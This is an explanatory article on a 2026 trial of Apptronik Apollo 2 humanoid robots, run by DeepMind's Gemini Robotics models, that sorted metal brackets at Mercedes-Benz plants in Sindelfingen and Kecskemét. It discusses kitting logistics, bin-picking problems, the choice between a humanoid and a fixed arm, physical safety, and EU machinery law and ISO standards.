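# Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots in the Mercedes-Benz factory trial with Gemini Robotics 2.5

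## The trial and the companies behind it

In 2026 the American robot maker Apptronik, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz tested humanoid robots on working production lines at two car plants, in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models controlled the movements of Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots, which picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, a job called kitting. DeepMind reported a success rate of 96% and described the project as a proof of concept, a test of whether something is possible before anyone commits to using it regularly.

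The result came out on 10 November 2026, when Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, launched the newest version of DeepMind's main robot-control model and called it the company's most capable yet. Most of the figures in the launch came from the laboratory, and the 96% applies only to the factory job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind had tried the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier baseline, depending on the task.

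The press coverage gives no start or end date for the trial. *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, makes clear that DeepMind had run it by the time it presented the model. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the preceding model, Gemini Robotics 2, on 30 July, and the factory robots ran on its successor. The runs that produced the 96% figure therefore probably took place between the summer and early November, unless DeepMind was already using a development version of the new model before it released the old one.

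The setting is better documented. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026), an article for the Argentine industry site AgendAR, describes the lines in both towns as active, as do 凤凰网 and Monitor. Working on an active line is more demanding than a demonstration in a mock-up, because the plant determines which parts arrive and the order in which they have to leave. It is still unclear how closely the robots' work fed into production, since none of these accounts mentions whether workers fitted the brackets that the robots had sorted, or whether a person checked each container first.

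DeepMind also left out most of what a production engineer would ask for. 凤凰网 lists the length of the trial, the number of attempts and the pace of the line among the missing figures, and Monitor adds the number of parts sorted and how often people had to help. There is also no separate result for each plant, so the robots could have done better at one site than another despite the overall 96%. Three days after the launch, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), from the car-industry news service Gasgoo, still placed the project in the proof-of-concept phase.

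### Humanoids and the models that control them

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human form: two arms, a torso and usually two legs. The usual argument for this shape is that factories, warehouses and homes already fit the human body, so a robot of similar size and reach can use the same shelves, bins and aisles without modification. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration of this with Apollo 2 and the earlier Gemini Robotics 2. After a single instruction to put away a watering can, the robot fetched it from a table, carried it to some shelves and stooped to put it in the correct bin at the bottom. The task in the Mercedes-Benz plants was narrower, and the accounts of it mention only arms and hands.

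Car plants have used robots for decades, but these are typically single arms that repeat a programmed movement inside a closed cell. This works very well when every part arrives in the same position, but it fails with a bin of brackets lying at random angles, because the robot has to look, choose a bracket it can reach, and work out a grip. Google DeepMind similarly complains that most existing robots follow a program or a human operator through narrow, repetitive sequences and cannot adapt when something changes.

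Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, defines it as converting vision and language input into motor control. It takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements, so an engineer does not have to write out a path for the hand. The same model can receive "pick up the watering can" and "take a bracket from the bin" and produce different movements for each, based on what the cameras show at that moment. Only a test can establish how reliably it does so for a particular object, which is one reason to try it in a factory.

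An embodied reasoning model (ER) worked alongside it. This kind of model interprets the scene, plans the steps and tracks progress, and leaves the movements to a VLA. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) described an earlier version as a high-level reasoning model for a robot. It could estimate how far a task had got and call other software, including a VLA, to carry out a step. In the trial, Gemini Robotics ER likewise kept track of the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The distinction matters in sequenced kitting because picking the wrong bracket is an error even if the robot grips it perfectly.

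Neither model begins with knowledge of a given robot or job. Developers first train a general model on a wide range of material, then train it further on data for the particular machine or task, a stage called post-training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* claims that the company can adapt that model to any two-armed robot in a few hours. The claim covers fitting the model to a new body, but not the further time needed to learn a specific factory's parts and containers to a production standard.

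Some of the data for such training comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator moves the robot's arms through the task while a computer records the camera images and matching movements as examples for the model. A teleoperated demonstration shows that the robot's arms and hands are good enough for the job, but a person does the seeing and deciding. 凤凰网 reports that Apollo 2 did the sorting autonomously in the Mercedes-Benz trial. An autonomous robot can still need a person to step in occasionally, for instance to free a jammed bracket or restart the system.

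### What each company contributes

Apptronik builds the robots and provides data from which its partner DeepMind's models can learn. The company, based in Austin, Texas, grew out of a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas. It showed its first Apollo humanoid in 2023 and Apollo 2 at the start of July 2026. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Apptronik had at the same time opened a large site in Austin, where it uses the robots to collect real-world data for training humanoids with DeepMind.

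DeepMind supplies those models and does not limit them to Apollo. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on the Franka Duo, a platform with simple two-fingered grippers, according to Gasgoo. Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, told The Next Web that the aim was an intelligence layer for every robot. For now, only Google's robotics partners can use the new model. Abel names Apptronik, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics among them, and notes that there is no public version, price or release date. Laboratories outside that group therefore cannot repeat the test with the same model.

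Mercedes-Benz supplies the plants and the job. Sindelfingen, near Stuttgart, is one of its largest and oldest sites and builds the S-Class, its flagship saloon. Kecskemét, south-east of Budapest, opened in 2012 and builds mainly compact cars. Using two plants with different products is a sensible precaution against results that depend on conditions at one workstation. Without figures for each plant, however, outsiders cannot tell how much the second site adds.

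### How the partnership developed

The three companies began working together in pairs. Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz announced their first commercial agreement in March 2024, to look for uses for Apollo in car manufacturing. Most of the uses they mentioned then involved carrying. The robot would bring parts to the line for workers to assemble, inspecting them on the way, and deliver containers of parts that someone had already kitted. By 2026 the robot was filling the containers itself, which demands more of its hands than carrying does, but less of its legs.

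In December 2024 Apptronik announced a partnership with DeepMind's robotics team to bring DeepMind's AI to Apptronik's humanoids. In February 2025 Apptronik announced a $350 million funding round that included Google. In March 2025 DeepMind released the first Gemini Robotics models and named Apptronik as its partner for building the next generation of humanoids.

Mercedes-Benz became a shareholder in Apptronik in the same month, investing a sum in the low tens of millions of euros. It disclosed that it was already testing Apollo at its digital factory campus in Berlin-Marienfelde and in Kecskemét. The tests covered carrying components to the line and making first quality checks. In Berlin, production workers taught the robots the job through teleoperation and augmented reality.

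These earlier tests put Apollo robots in Kecskemét more than a year and a half before DeepMind published its result, so Apptronik and the plant's staff had time to learn about each other. The 2026 trial used a newer robot and newer control models for a different job, but Apptronik was already familiar with the factory. The partners have not disclosed how much additional preparation the bracket job needed, which is one of the more useful details they could still provide.

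### Who gains from a good result

All three partners have a financial interest in the trial's success. Apptronik's is the most direct, since it wants to sell or lease robots in large numbers. On 16 November, six days after DeepMind's announcement, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reported a warehouse agreement that depends on successful trials. DeepMind was launching a product, and both Mercedes-Benz and Google, which owns DeepMind, had invested in Apptronik.

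Mercedes-Benz has more mixed incentives than the other two companies. As a shareholder, it gains if Apptronik looks promising, but if a robot put the wrong bracket in a container, the carmaker's own workers would have to find the mistake or its line would have to wait. That gives it a reason to be strict about what counts as good enough, which would make its own assessment unusually informative. The public account has so far come from the other companies. The 96% is DeepMind's figure, and Abel, Gasgoo, 凤凰网 and Monitor quote nobody from Mercedes-Benz on how the robots performed or whether the company wants to keep them.

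## Kitting, the job the robots were given

Car plants prepare kits because they build many different cars on the same line. Consecutive cars can differ in steering side, suspension or sound system, and each of these choices can change small parts, including the brackets that hold cables, pipes and sensors in place. Ten options with two choices each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different cars. Only some of those options matter at any one workstation, but the worker there may still have to choose from a dozen similar brackets for every car.

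A plant can put a bin of every variant beside the line, which works well when there are few variants but takes up a lot of room when there are many. If a worker fits four brackets and each comes in three versions, the station needs twelve bins. Bins 40 centimetres wide would fill a rack 4.8 metres long, roughly the length of a car. The worker would have to walk along it and read labels within the takt time, the interval at which the line must finish one vehicle. In a high-volume plant, that is often about a minute.

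Kitting moves this choice away from the line. Someone in a preparation area picks the right parts for a particular car and puts them in a container, and the assembly worker takes whatever is in it. The worker walks less and no longer needs a rack beside the line, but the plant has to handle every part one more time. The worker is also less likely to notice a mistake, because there are no other variants nearby for comparison.

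Engineers often distinguish kitting from sequencing. A kit contains different parts for one car, while a sequenced container holds versions of the same part in the order the cars will arrive. Reports on the Mercedes-Benz trial call the robots' task kitting, but what they describe has features of both. Abel writes that the robots arranged the brackets in trays, in the sequence each car moving along the line needed, and 凤凰网 calls the trays sequencing containers. It is unclear whether each tray served one car or several.

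### From the bulk bin to the car

Suppliers usually ship small brackets loose in large bins. The parts are cheap and sturdy, so separate compartments would add packaging and transport costs for little benefit. Logistics workers bring the bins to the preparation area with the brackets lying however they fell.

The plant sets the order in which it will build the cars. German carmakers call this order the *Perlenkette*, or string of pearls. Production software converts it into a list of part numbers for each workstation, and a picker works through the list, filling one container after another. A cart or small tow train then takes the full containers to the line, where the assembly worker empties them and sends them back.

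The robots did the picking in the middle of this chain, whereas the partners' 2024 plans mostly concerned the next stage, carrying. Picking is harder to automate because a heap of brackets looks different after every pick. A full container has a known shape and a handle, so a simple wheeled vehicle can move it.

### One bracket at a time

Taking loose, randomly placed parts from a container is called bin picking. Engineers have worked on it for decades, and its typical failures are well understood. DeepMind has not broken down the 4% of failures, so it is unknown which types occurred in Sindelfingen and Kecskemét. The problems below are general to bin picking, not findings from the trial.

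宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line. Cardenas did not specify whether the lighting, the parts or something else about the factory caused the drop.

The robot needs to know which bracket comes next and where it belongs. If the plant takes a car off the line for a repair, every car behind it moves up one place, and a robot still following the old list will fill containers for the wrong cars. In the trial the robots picked in line order, so they must have received the production sequence. It could have come through a direct connection to the plant's software or from a person who entered it. Manual entry would leave more of the job to people.

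The difficulty of finding the right bracket depends on what each bin contains. If every bin holds a single part number, the robot can identify a bracket by the bin it came from, but if a bin holds several, the robot has to tell them apart by sight. Abel describes the bins as randomly filled, which fits either arrangement. Blanco (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5: el modelo VLA de DeepMind*, a post for the web-hosting company Donweb, calls the brackets mixed, which suggests that a bin holds several part numbers but doesn't confirm it.

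Look-alike variants are a serious problem in a mixed bin. Brackets for the left and right sides of a car are often mirror images, and two versions may differ only in the position of one hole. If another bracket covers that hole, the robot can't identify the part even from a sharp camera image. It has to move something or pick up the part and look at it from another side.

Metal parts are also hard to measure with 3D cameras. Many of these cameras project a pattern onto the scene and calculate distances from how it bends. Others compare the images from two lenses. Bare or zinc-coated steel can reflect a lamp straight into the camera, which leaves holes in the depth image or creates surfaces that do not exist. A robot that relies on such an image may close its fingers in front of a bracket or push them into it.

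Brackets can be hard to pick out of a bin. Their hooks, flanges and holes tangle easily, so a robot that lifts one may bring up a second. Flat pieces can lie against the bottom with no edge for a finger to get under. A bracket in a corner may be visible but out of reach, because the hand would hit the wall of the bin first. The last few parts are therefore often harder to grasp than the first hundred, and a robot will score better in a test that starts each run with a full bin than in one where it has to empty the bin.

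A poor grasp may fail only once the arm is moving. If the fingers close too far from the bracket's centre of gravity, the bracket can swing or slip, then fall back into the bin, onto the floor or into the wrong part of the tray. A fall into the bin is harmless because the robot can try again, but a bracket that lands in the tray unnoticed is much worse.

The bracket comes out of the bin at a random angle, but it may fit into the container in only one orientation. Sometimes the robot only has to turn its wrist. At other times its fingers cover the surface that has to go into the slot, so it must pass the bracket to its other hand or put it down and pick it up again. The robot could drop the bracket each time it changes its grip.

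The shape of the container strongly affects how hard the job is. Dropping a bracket into an open compartment is easy, but fitting it into a closely shaped holder requires precision of a few millimetres or better. Gasgoo mentions only "designated containers". A 96% success rate would be a considerably stronger result with shaped holders than with open compartments.

When placing a part, the robot can put the right bracket in the wrong slot, leave it resting on the rim, or knock a neighbouring part out of position. Knocking a neighbouring part undoes an earlier successful pick, and the robot can easily miss this if it checks only the bracket it has just released.

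**Checking and moving on.** Finally, the robot or a separate system has to check that the slot contains what the list requires. In the trial, an embodied reasoning model tracked the workflow. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes how this type of model judges success and failure from continuous video instead of still images, so it can detect an action going wrong halfway through. None of the reports on the trial identifies which version of the model the robots used.

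Such a check can raise a false alarm or miss an error. A false alarm makes the robot repeat a good pick, which takes a few extra seconds, while a missed error sends a bad container to the line. Plants can add a second check that does not use the same cameras, such as weighing the tray. Weighing reveals a missing or extra bracket but does not distinguish two mirror-image parts.

### An illustration with three cars

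Suppose a worker fits three brackets to each car, one for cables, one for a suspension sensor and one for a loudspeaker. Each bracket comes in two versions, and a tray with nine slots holds the brackets for three successive cars. The cars and part numbers in this example are invented.

| Car | Specification | Cable bracket | Sensor bracket | Loudspeaker bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left-hand drive, standard suspension, standard sound | A1 | B1 | C1 |
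| 2 | Right-hand drive, standard suspension, premium sound | A2 | B1 | C2 |
| 3 | Left-hand drive, air suspension, standard sound | A1 | B2 | C1 |

The robot has to make nine picks from six part numbers, in the order A1, B1, C1, A2, B1, C2, A1, B2, C1. If it drops the first bracket without detecting it and puts B1 in the first empty slot, every later bracket also ends up one slot too early. The robot has chosen eight brackets correctly, but all of them are misplaced and the ninth slot is empty.

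An assembly worker would probably see the problem with that tray at a glance. A swap is harder to notice. If the robot exchanges A1 and A2 between the first two cars, the tray is still full, with a cable bracket everywhere there should be one. Two of the nine picks are wrong, and they affect two of the three cars. This is also why the success rate can be much lower for whole trays than for single brackets.

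On the line, the worker on car 2 holds the swapped left-hand-drive bracket against the body and finds that the holes do not line up. If the takt time is 60 seconds and fitting the three brackets takes 45, the worker has 15 seconds to spare. If finding the right bracket takes 40, the worker is 25 seconds late and has to follow the car into the next station, leave the job for someone to finish later, or stop the line. If 100 people work on that section, a 25-second stop wastes 2,500 seconds of their time, or about 42 minutes.

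That is still the better outcome, because the worker has noticed the mistake. Some wrong brackets fit because the holes match, but the arm is a centimetre too short, and nobody notices until a cable further down the line doesn't reach its connector or an inspector hears a rattle. By then other workers may have covered the bracket with trim that someone has to remove.

By contrast, a robot that drops a bracket and immediately picks up another loses a few seconds in the preparation area. Plants normally keep some finished containers in reserve, so the delay does not affect the assembly line. The number of errors that leave the preparation area matters most to the assembly worker, so a robot that often fails to grasp parts but does a reliable final check could be more useful than one that grasps well and never checks.

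### How plants do the job now

In many plants, a person does this work with a pick-to-light system. Each bin has a small lamp and often a display for the quantity. When the next order arrives, the lamp on the correct bin comes on. The picker takes a part and confirms by pressing a button or reaching through a light beam. A second set of lamps can mark the correct slot in the container. Other plants use scanners, spoken instructions through a headset or a printed list.

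The lamps remove most of the need to remember and search, but the picker still does the work that is hard to automate. People can separate two tangled brackets without thinking about it and feel when they have picked up one too many. Mistakes are still possible, because a picker can reach into the neighbouring bin, and the lamp will still mark a bin that someone has refilled with the wrong part.

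Abel writes that a human worker does this task with practically no errors. That is plausible for an experienced picker with good equipment, but Abel gives no figure or source, and Monitor notes that Google published no comparison with people. The most useful benchmark would be the error rate of the pickers who normally prepare these brackets in the two plants. Mercedes-Benz could measure the pickers and the robots in the same way, by checking for errors when containers reach the line.

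The established way to automate the job is with a fixed arm and a 3D camera. The camera, typically mounted above the bin, records the visible surfaces as a cloud of points. Software compares the cloud with the computer drawing of the bracket and calculates the position and angle of each bracket it recognises. It then selects one with enough free space around it, chooses from a set of suitable grips and plans a path that keeps the arm clear of the bin. If the bracket needs a different grip for placing, the arm can set it down on a small table and pick it up again with that grip.

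Engineers can make this easier by designing the equipment around the part. A magnet or suction cup may hold a bracket where fingers would struggle, although a magnet also tends to pick up two at once. A vibrating feeder can separate and align the brackets before the arm touches them. Engineers can also ask the supplier to deliver the parts in trays with fixed positions, which avoids picking from a heap. These solutions are dependable for a part that stays the same for years, but they become less attractive with dozens of variants, each needing its own feeder or tray.

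Published results for robotic picking are difficult to compare with the trial. In 2019 Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a stationary robot with a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper cleared bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects with more than 95% reliability, close to the 96% DeepMind reported seven years later. But the Berkeley robot could take the objects in any order, whereas kitting requires putting a particular bracket in a particular slot. The Berkeley robot also handled a variety of objects, while the Mercedes-Benz robots could specialise in a limited range of brackets.

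DeepMind's earlier figures are more comparable. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates for the predecessor of the model in the trial. On the Franka Duo, it reached 74.2% for general picking and placing, 78.9% for kitting various tools and 89.6% for precise insertion. On Apollo with five-fingered hands, the rates ranged from 32% for a dustpan task to 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, with only 36% for screwing one in.

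The 96% is higher than any of these, but it comes from a newer model with additional training for one job, so better general ability cannot explain all of the increase. The July figures show that DeepMind's models could already handle kitting moderately well with much simpler hardware than a humanoid. They don't prove that grippers are better than hands, because the hands were tested on bin bags and light bulbs and the grippers on picking and inserting.

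### A humanoid or a fixed arm?

The usual argument for humanoids is that workplaces already fit the human body, and it applies well to a preparation area with bins at several heights. DeepMind writes on the Gemini Robotics 2.5 product page that the model lets a robot step, squat and bend instead of only reaching from one position. A mid-sized arm reaches about a metre from its base. That may be enough for a dozen small bins, but for fifty the plant would need a rail, several arms or a system that brings the bins to the robot.

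A humanoid could also do more than one job. It could fill a tray and carry it to the line, or move to a different station when demand changes. A plant that rearranges its preparation area every few months might prefer a humanoid to rebuilding a fixed cell each time. Two hands are useful for passing a bracket from one to the other, although a fixed machine can also have two arms.

None of this was essential to the job the reports describe. If the bins and trays stood within reach, the legs mainly held up the upper body, and a pair of arms on a stand could have done the same job with fewer joints to break down and no risk of falling. Wheels may be the better choice on a flat factory floor even for a job that involves moving around. Google itself writes that "a wheeled rover excels indoors" and sees a possible advantage for humanoids on uneven terrain.

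A control model that can learn to handle a new bracket from examples is valuable in a plant with many variants, but a carmaker could get much of that flexibility without buying a humanoid, since the model also runs on the Franka Duo. The humanoid's separate advantage is that it can reach places and combine tasks that a stationary machine cannot. A test of that advantage would have to include several racks, the trip to the line and a change of job during the shift.

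For a single station with a stable set of brackets, the fixed arm looks like the stronger option, even before considering price and speed. The humanoid becomes more competitive as the number of bins grows and the layout changes more often. The two can also work together, and Google describes Apollo 2 and a Franka machine cooperating on a task under Gemini Robotics ER 2. In a car plant, stationary arms could do the repetitive picking while a mobile robot replaced empty bins and took the finished trays to the line. DeepMind has not published a test comparing the two machines with the same model and the same brackets, though one would be straightforward to set up.

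## The Apollo 2 robot and physical safety

Apptronik builds Apollo 2 with either legs or a wheeled base. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Apptronik открыла Robot Park в Остине и представила Apollo 2*, reports that the company intends the wheeled version to fit existing industrial standards for mobile machines. The legged version is for more complicated places, where a robot needs maximum freedom of movement. The reports on the Mercedes-Benz trial do not specify which version sorted the brackets. A legged robot needs power to stay upright, so the choice of base affects how a plant can protect the people nearby.

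The first Apollo offered a similar choice. Robotics 24/7's *Apollo Humanoid From Apptronik Designed to Transform the Nature of Work* described it as a modular machine that could work as a full humanoid, a torso on wheels or a torso on a fixed mount.

### Size, payload and battery

The Robot Report lists the first Apollo as 172 cm tall and 72.5 kg, with a payload of 25 kg, and says Apptronik expected a swappable battery to run the robot for four hours. NASA, which worked with the company on earlier projects, lists the same size and payload.

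The most detailed figures for Apollo 2 come from humanoid.guide, a third-party directory. An entry that appears to describe the new robot lists a height of 173 cm, a weight of 75 kg, a payload of 25 kg, a top speed of 5 km/h and four hours per battery. These figures are so close to the first Apollo's that the entry's compiler may have copied some of them. If they are right, the new robot is about the same size as the first and no stronger, and its improvements are in other areas.

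The directory also classifies the robot as a prototype. Darth Sahara similarly writes that Apptronik uses both versions to collect data rather than as finished products, and is already developing an Apollo 3. A plant that bought robots for regular work might therefore get a different machine from the one in the trial.

Darth Sahara, 宋 and Gasgoo do not give the arms' reach, the joints' strength, the number and position of the cameras, or the charging time. For kitting, camera position matters as much as reach, because the robot's hand can block a head camera's view as the fingers close on a bracket, whereas a wrist camera moves with the hand.

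A payload of 25 kg is far more than brackets require, and it means little without a distance. Holding 25 kg half a metre in front of the shoulders loads those joints with about 123 newton-metres, twice as much as at a quarter of a metre. The load also affects balance. If a 75 kg robot holds 25 kg half a metre in front of its own centre of gravity, the combined centre of gravity moves forward by

25 × 0.5 / (75 + 25) = 0.125 metres.

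That is enough to bring it close to the toes, so the robot has to lean back. A 300-gram bracket at the same distance moves it 2 millimetres. The weight of the brackets therefore poses little difficulty for a balancing robot, and a good result on sorting them gives little information about how well it would carry full containers.

At four hours per battery, the robot needs at least one battery change in an eight-hour shift. Removing the battery from a legged robot also removes the power that keeps it standing, so it needs a second power source or something to hold it up during the change. A cable would avoid the problem at a fixed station, but none of these reports describes how the robots in the plants got their power.

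### Five fingers or two

A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which it can move. A hinge has one, as does a gripper with two parallel jaws, because each only opens and closes. A shoulder has three. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apollo 2 with the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand that has 22. This is close to the 21 in a common model of the human hand, four for each finger and five for the thumb, but the count does not measure strength or sense of touch.

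With the extra joints, a five-fingered hand can sometimes turn a bracket by rolling it between thumb and fingers, whereas a gripper has to let go and grasp it again. The hand can also touch an irregular part at several points and push a neighbouring bracket aside with a free finger. DeepMind used the SharpaWave to tie knots and seal a zip-lock bag, both of which are awkward with two jaws.

Hands with these abilities are less reliable than grippers. If each of the 22 degrees of freedom has its own motor, a pair of hands contains 44 motors, compared with two in a pair of grippers. At an invented failure rate of one in a thousand per motor per week, the grippers would lose a motor about once in 500 weeks and the hands about once in 23, though a hand may still work with one stiff finger.

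A hand is also wider than a slim pair of jaws, so it is harder to fit into the corner of a bin. Sharp edges on sheet metal can wear down soft fingertips. The control model has to set 22 finger movements at every moment instead of one, so a grasp can go slightly wrong in many more ways.

It is unclear which hand the robots used in the plants. Gasgoo writes of "dexterous hands", which suggests fingers rather than a simple gripper, but it mentions the 22 degrees of freedom only in a general description of Apollo 2. humanoid.guide reported that DeepMind had run the preceding model on Apollo 2 with two types of hand, the SharpaWave and one from the Chinese manufacturer Inspire. Inspire's common hands have six motors each. The directory entry lists 35 degrees of freedom for the whole robot and 12 for the hands, which would fit a pair of Inspire hands but not a pair of SharpaWaves.

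A carmaker would want to know which hand the robots used before drawing conclusions from the 96%. If they reached it with the simpler hand, a plant could buy cheaper and sturdier hardware than the 22-jointed hand in DeepMind's demonstrations. Apptronik's page on kitting describes Apollo taking car parts from several bins and placing each in its own compartment of a divided container. If the Mercedes-Benz containers were like this, the robots may have had little need to turn brackets in their fingers.

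### Standing or walking

Until July 2026, DeepMind's models could control only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Parada presented Gemini Robotics 2 as the first to control the whole robot, including walking and crouching. The model in the Mercedes-Benz plants was newer and could presumably have done the same.

The accounts of the trial mention only arms and hands, so the robots most likely stood at fixed stations. If they stood on legs, software still had to keep them balanced. Makers of humanoids usually leave this to a separate, much faster controller, which reads tilt sensors and joint positions hundreds of times a second and adjusts the ankles, knees and hips. If that controller failed, the robot could fall even if the Gemini models were sorting well.

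### When the power goes off

An industrial arm bolted to the floor is comparatively easy to stop. When someone cuts the power, springs clamp brakes onto the joints and the arm stays roughly where it is. A robot on two feet has no equally safe position to stop in. If its joints go slack, it collapses in about half a second. If brakes lock them, the robot may remain standing, but a push can tip it over, and it will probably fall if it was mid-step.

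When a 75 kg robot topples, its centre of gravity drops by about 0.8 metres, which releases almost 600 joules. If a robot 1.73 metres tall falls stiffly and its weight is spread evenly from head to foot, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (26 km/h). Anyone within 1.73 metres of the robot is in danger, and the danger area extends further when its arms are stretched out to a bin.

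The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for machines, numbered 0 to 2. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. A category 0 stop can itself cause an accident with a legged robot, which needs power to balance. Category 1 gives the robot time to crouch or sit down before the motors switch off, and category 2 lets it hold its arms still while it continues to balance.

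The two gentler stops help little if the controller is at fault. A worker presses an emergency stop because the robot is doing something wrong, and the computer that caused the error may be the one that has to lower the robot safely. The designer can add a second, simpler controller that only lowers the robot. This reduces the risk of a fall but doesn't remove it, because the second controller still needs working motors, working sensors and a charged battery.

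Mechanical support is less elegant but more dependable. Laboratories often hang a humanoid from an overhead frame, which catches it if it falls. A plant could do the same at a fixed station, give the robot a seat or a clamp at the hips, or use a wheeled base broad and heavy enough to stand without power. Each option takes away some of the freedom of movement that legs provide, but a robot that sorts brackets in one place needs little of it.

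### Protecting the people nearby

The traditional protection is separation. A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach, and a switch on the gate stops the machine if anyone opens it. Where a fence would be in the way, a laser scanner can watch the floor and trigger a stop when someone comes too close. Engineers calculate the distance from the time the machine needs to stop. In a simplified version of the usual formula,

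S = K × T + C,

where K is the walking speed of a person, usually 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for an outstretched arm, here 0.85 metres. An arm that stops in half a second needs S = 1.65 metres. A humanoid that takes two seconds to sit down needs 4.05 metres, and if it might still topple, the plant has to add the length of the fall. At that size the protected area takes up much of the space that a humanoid was supposed to save.

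A plant can also let people and robots share the space and limit the robot's speed and force so that a collision does not injure anyone. Guidance published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2016, TS 15066, gives a limit of about 1.6 joules for the energy that a brief impact may transfer to a person's chest. A light, slow arm can stay below that limit, but a toppling Apollo 2 would release more than 350 times that much energy. Limits on the arms therefore do not make a legged robot safe to stand beside. The sharp edge of a bracket can also cut skin at a force that would be harmless from a padded finger.

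A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a sensor detects a person or a fault, so nobody has to press the emergency button. Apptronik advertised a similar feature for the first Apollo, which was supposed to pause when an object moved into a zone around it. According to Parada, DeepMind's embodied reasoning model can also trigger a stop when someone gets too close. A factory would normally use such a model in addition to a scanner with its own safety certificate, because it is very hard to prove how often a large neural network will fail to detect a person.

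None of the accounts of the trial by 宋, Gasgoo, Abel or Monitor mentions safeguards in Sindelfingen or Kecskemét such as fences, scanners, supports, speed limits or staff standing by with a stop button. WardsAuto quoted Jörg Burzer, then the Mercedes-Benz board member responsible for production, as saying of earlier tests, "We're training tasks away from the workforce." The company may have kept people away from the robots in 2026 as well.

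The missing details also affect how to interpret the success rate. A robot that works behind a fence can move its arms faster than one beside a person, and nobody walks through its cameras' view. If Mercedes-Benz later removed the fence, the robots might have to work more slowly or stop more often, even if they sorted the brackets just as accurately.

Safety engineers assess a robot together with its tool, its workpiece and its surroundings. The same Apollo 2 could be acceptable with a box of foam parts but not with sharp brackets at face height. The "Yes" under "Safe with humans" in the humanoid.guide directory entry is therefore too simple.

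### The law in Germany and Hungary

EU machinery law is the same in both countries and binding on manufacturers. At the time of the trial, the law in force was the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks, then attach a CE mark to declare that it meets the requirements. Several of these requirements are difficult for a balancing robot to meet. A power interruption must not cause a dangerous situation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use.

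The Directive exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. An active production line is not a laboratory in the ordinary sense, so calling the trial a "proof of concept" probably did not release the partners from these duties. If Apptronik supplied the robots as incomplete machines, whoever combined them with hands, bins and safeguards became responsible for the finished system. National laws that implement a separate EU directive on work equipment also require the employer to assess the risk to its workers.

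A new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, ten weeks after DeepMind published its result. Robots already on the EU market may stay in use, but robots delivered later must meet the new rules. These rules include requirements for mobile machines that work without constant human control and for protecting safety software from tampering.

Two of the changes could affect Apollo 2 directly. An outside body must assess certain safety systems that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. If a plant relied on a Gemini model to detect people and stop the robot, this rule might apply, although it is unclear how it applies to a model that no longer learns once in use. The Regulation also covers substantial modifications, including digital ones. Whoever carries out an update that the manufacturer had not planned for takes on the manufacturer's duties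 if the update creates a new hazard and makes further protection necessary. DeepMind replaced its main robot model after little more than three months in 2026, so a plant would have to check whether each new version counts as a substantial modification.

### The missing standard for legged robots

Technical standards turn these general requirements into specific ones that engineers can test. They are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows a standard on the European Commission's official list can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application and includes much of the earlier guidance on sharing space with people. The testing company TÜV Rheinland uses ISO 10218 together with ISO 13849, which covers the reliability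 of control systems that perform safety functions.

None of three ISO safety standards fully covers a legged humanoid in a car plant. ISO 10218 was not written for robots that might fall over, and ISO noted in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that need active balancing, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not deal with industrial workplaces.

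ISO 25785-1 should close this gap. It applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO's committee draft includes legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, in workplaces not generally open to the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. The standard could therefore exclude an Apollo 2 while a person steers it around the factory to record training data, but cover it once it walks by itself.

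The standard is still being developed. *ISO/WD 25785-1*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that the comment period for a working draft ended in June 2025. *prEN ISO 25785-1*, from the German institute (DIN), shows that work on the European version began on 9 January 2026. DIN began the German version on 2 March. The ISO committee was still reviewing its draft in June 2026. A wider vote and final approval normally follow, so publication before 2027 is unlikely.

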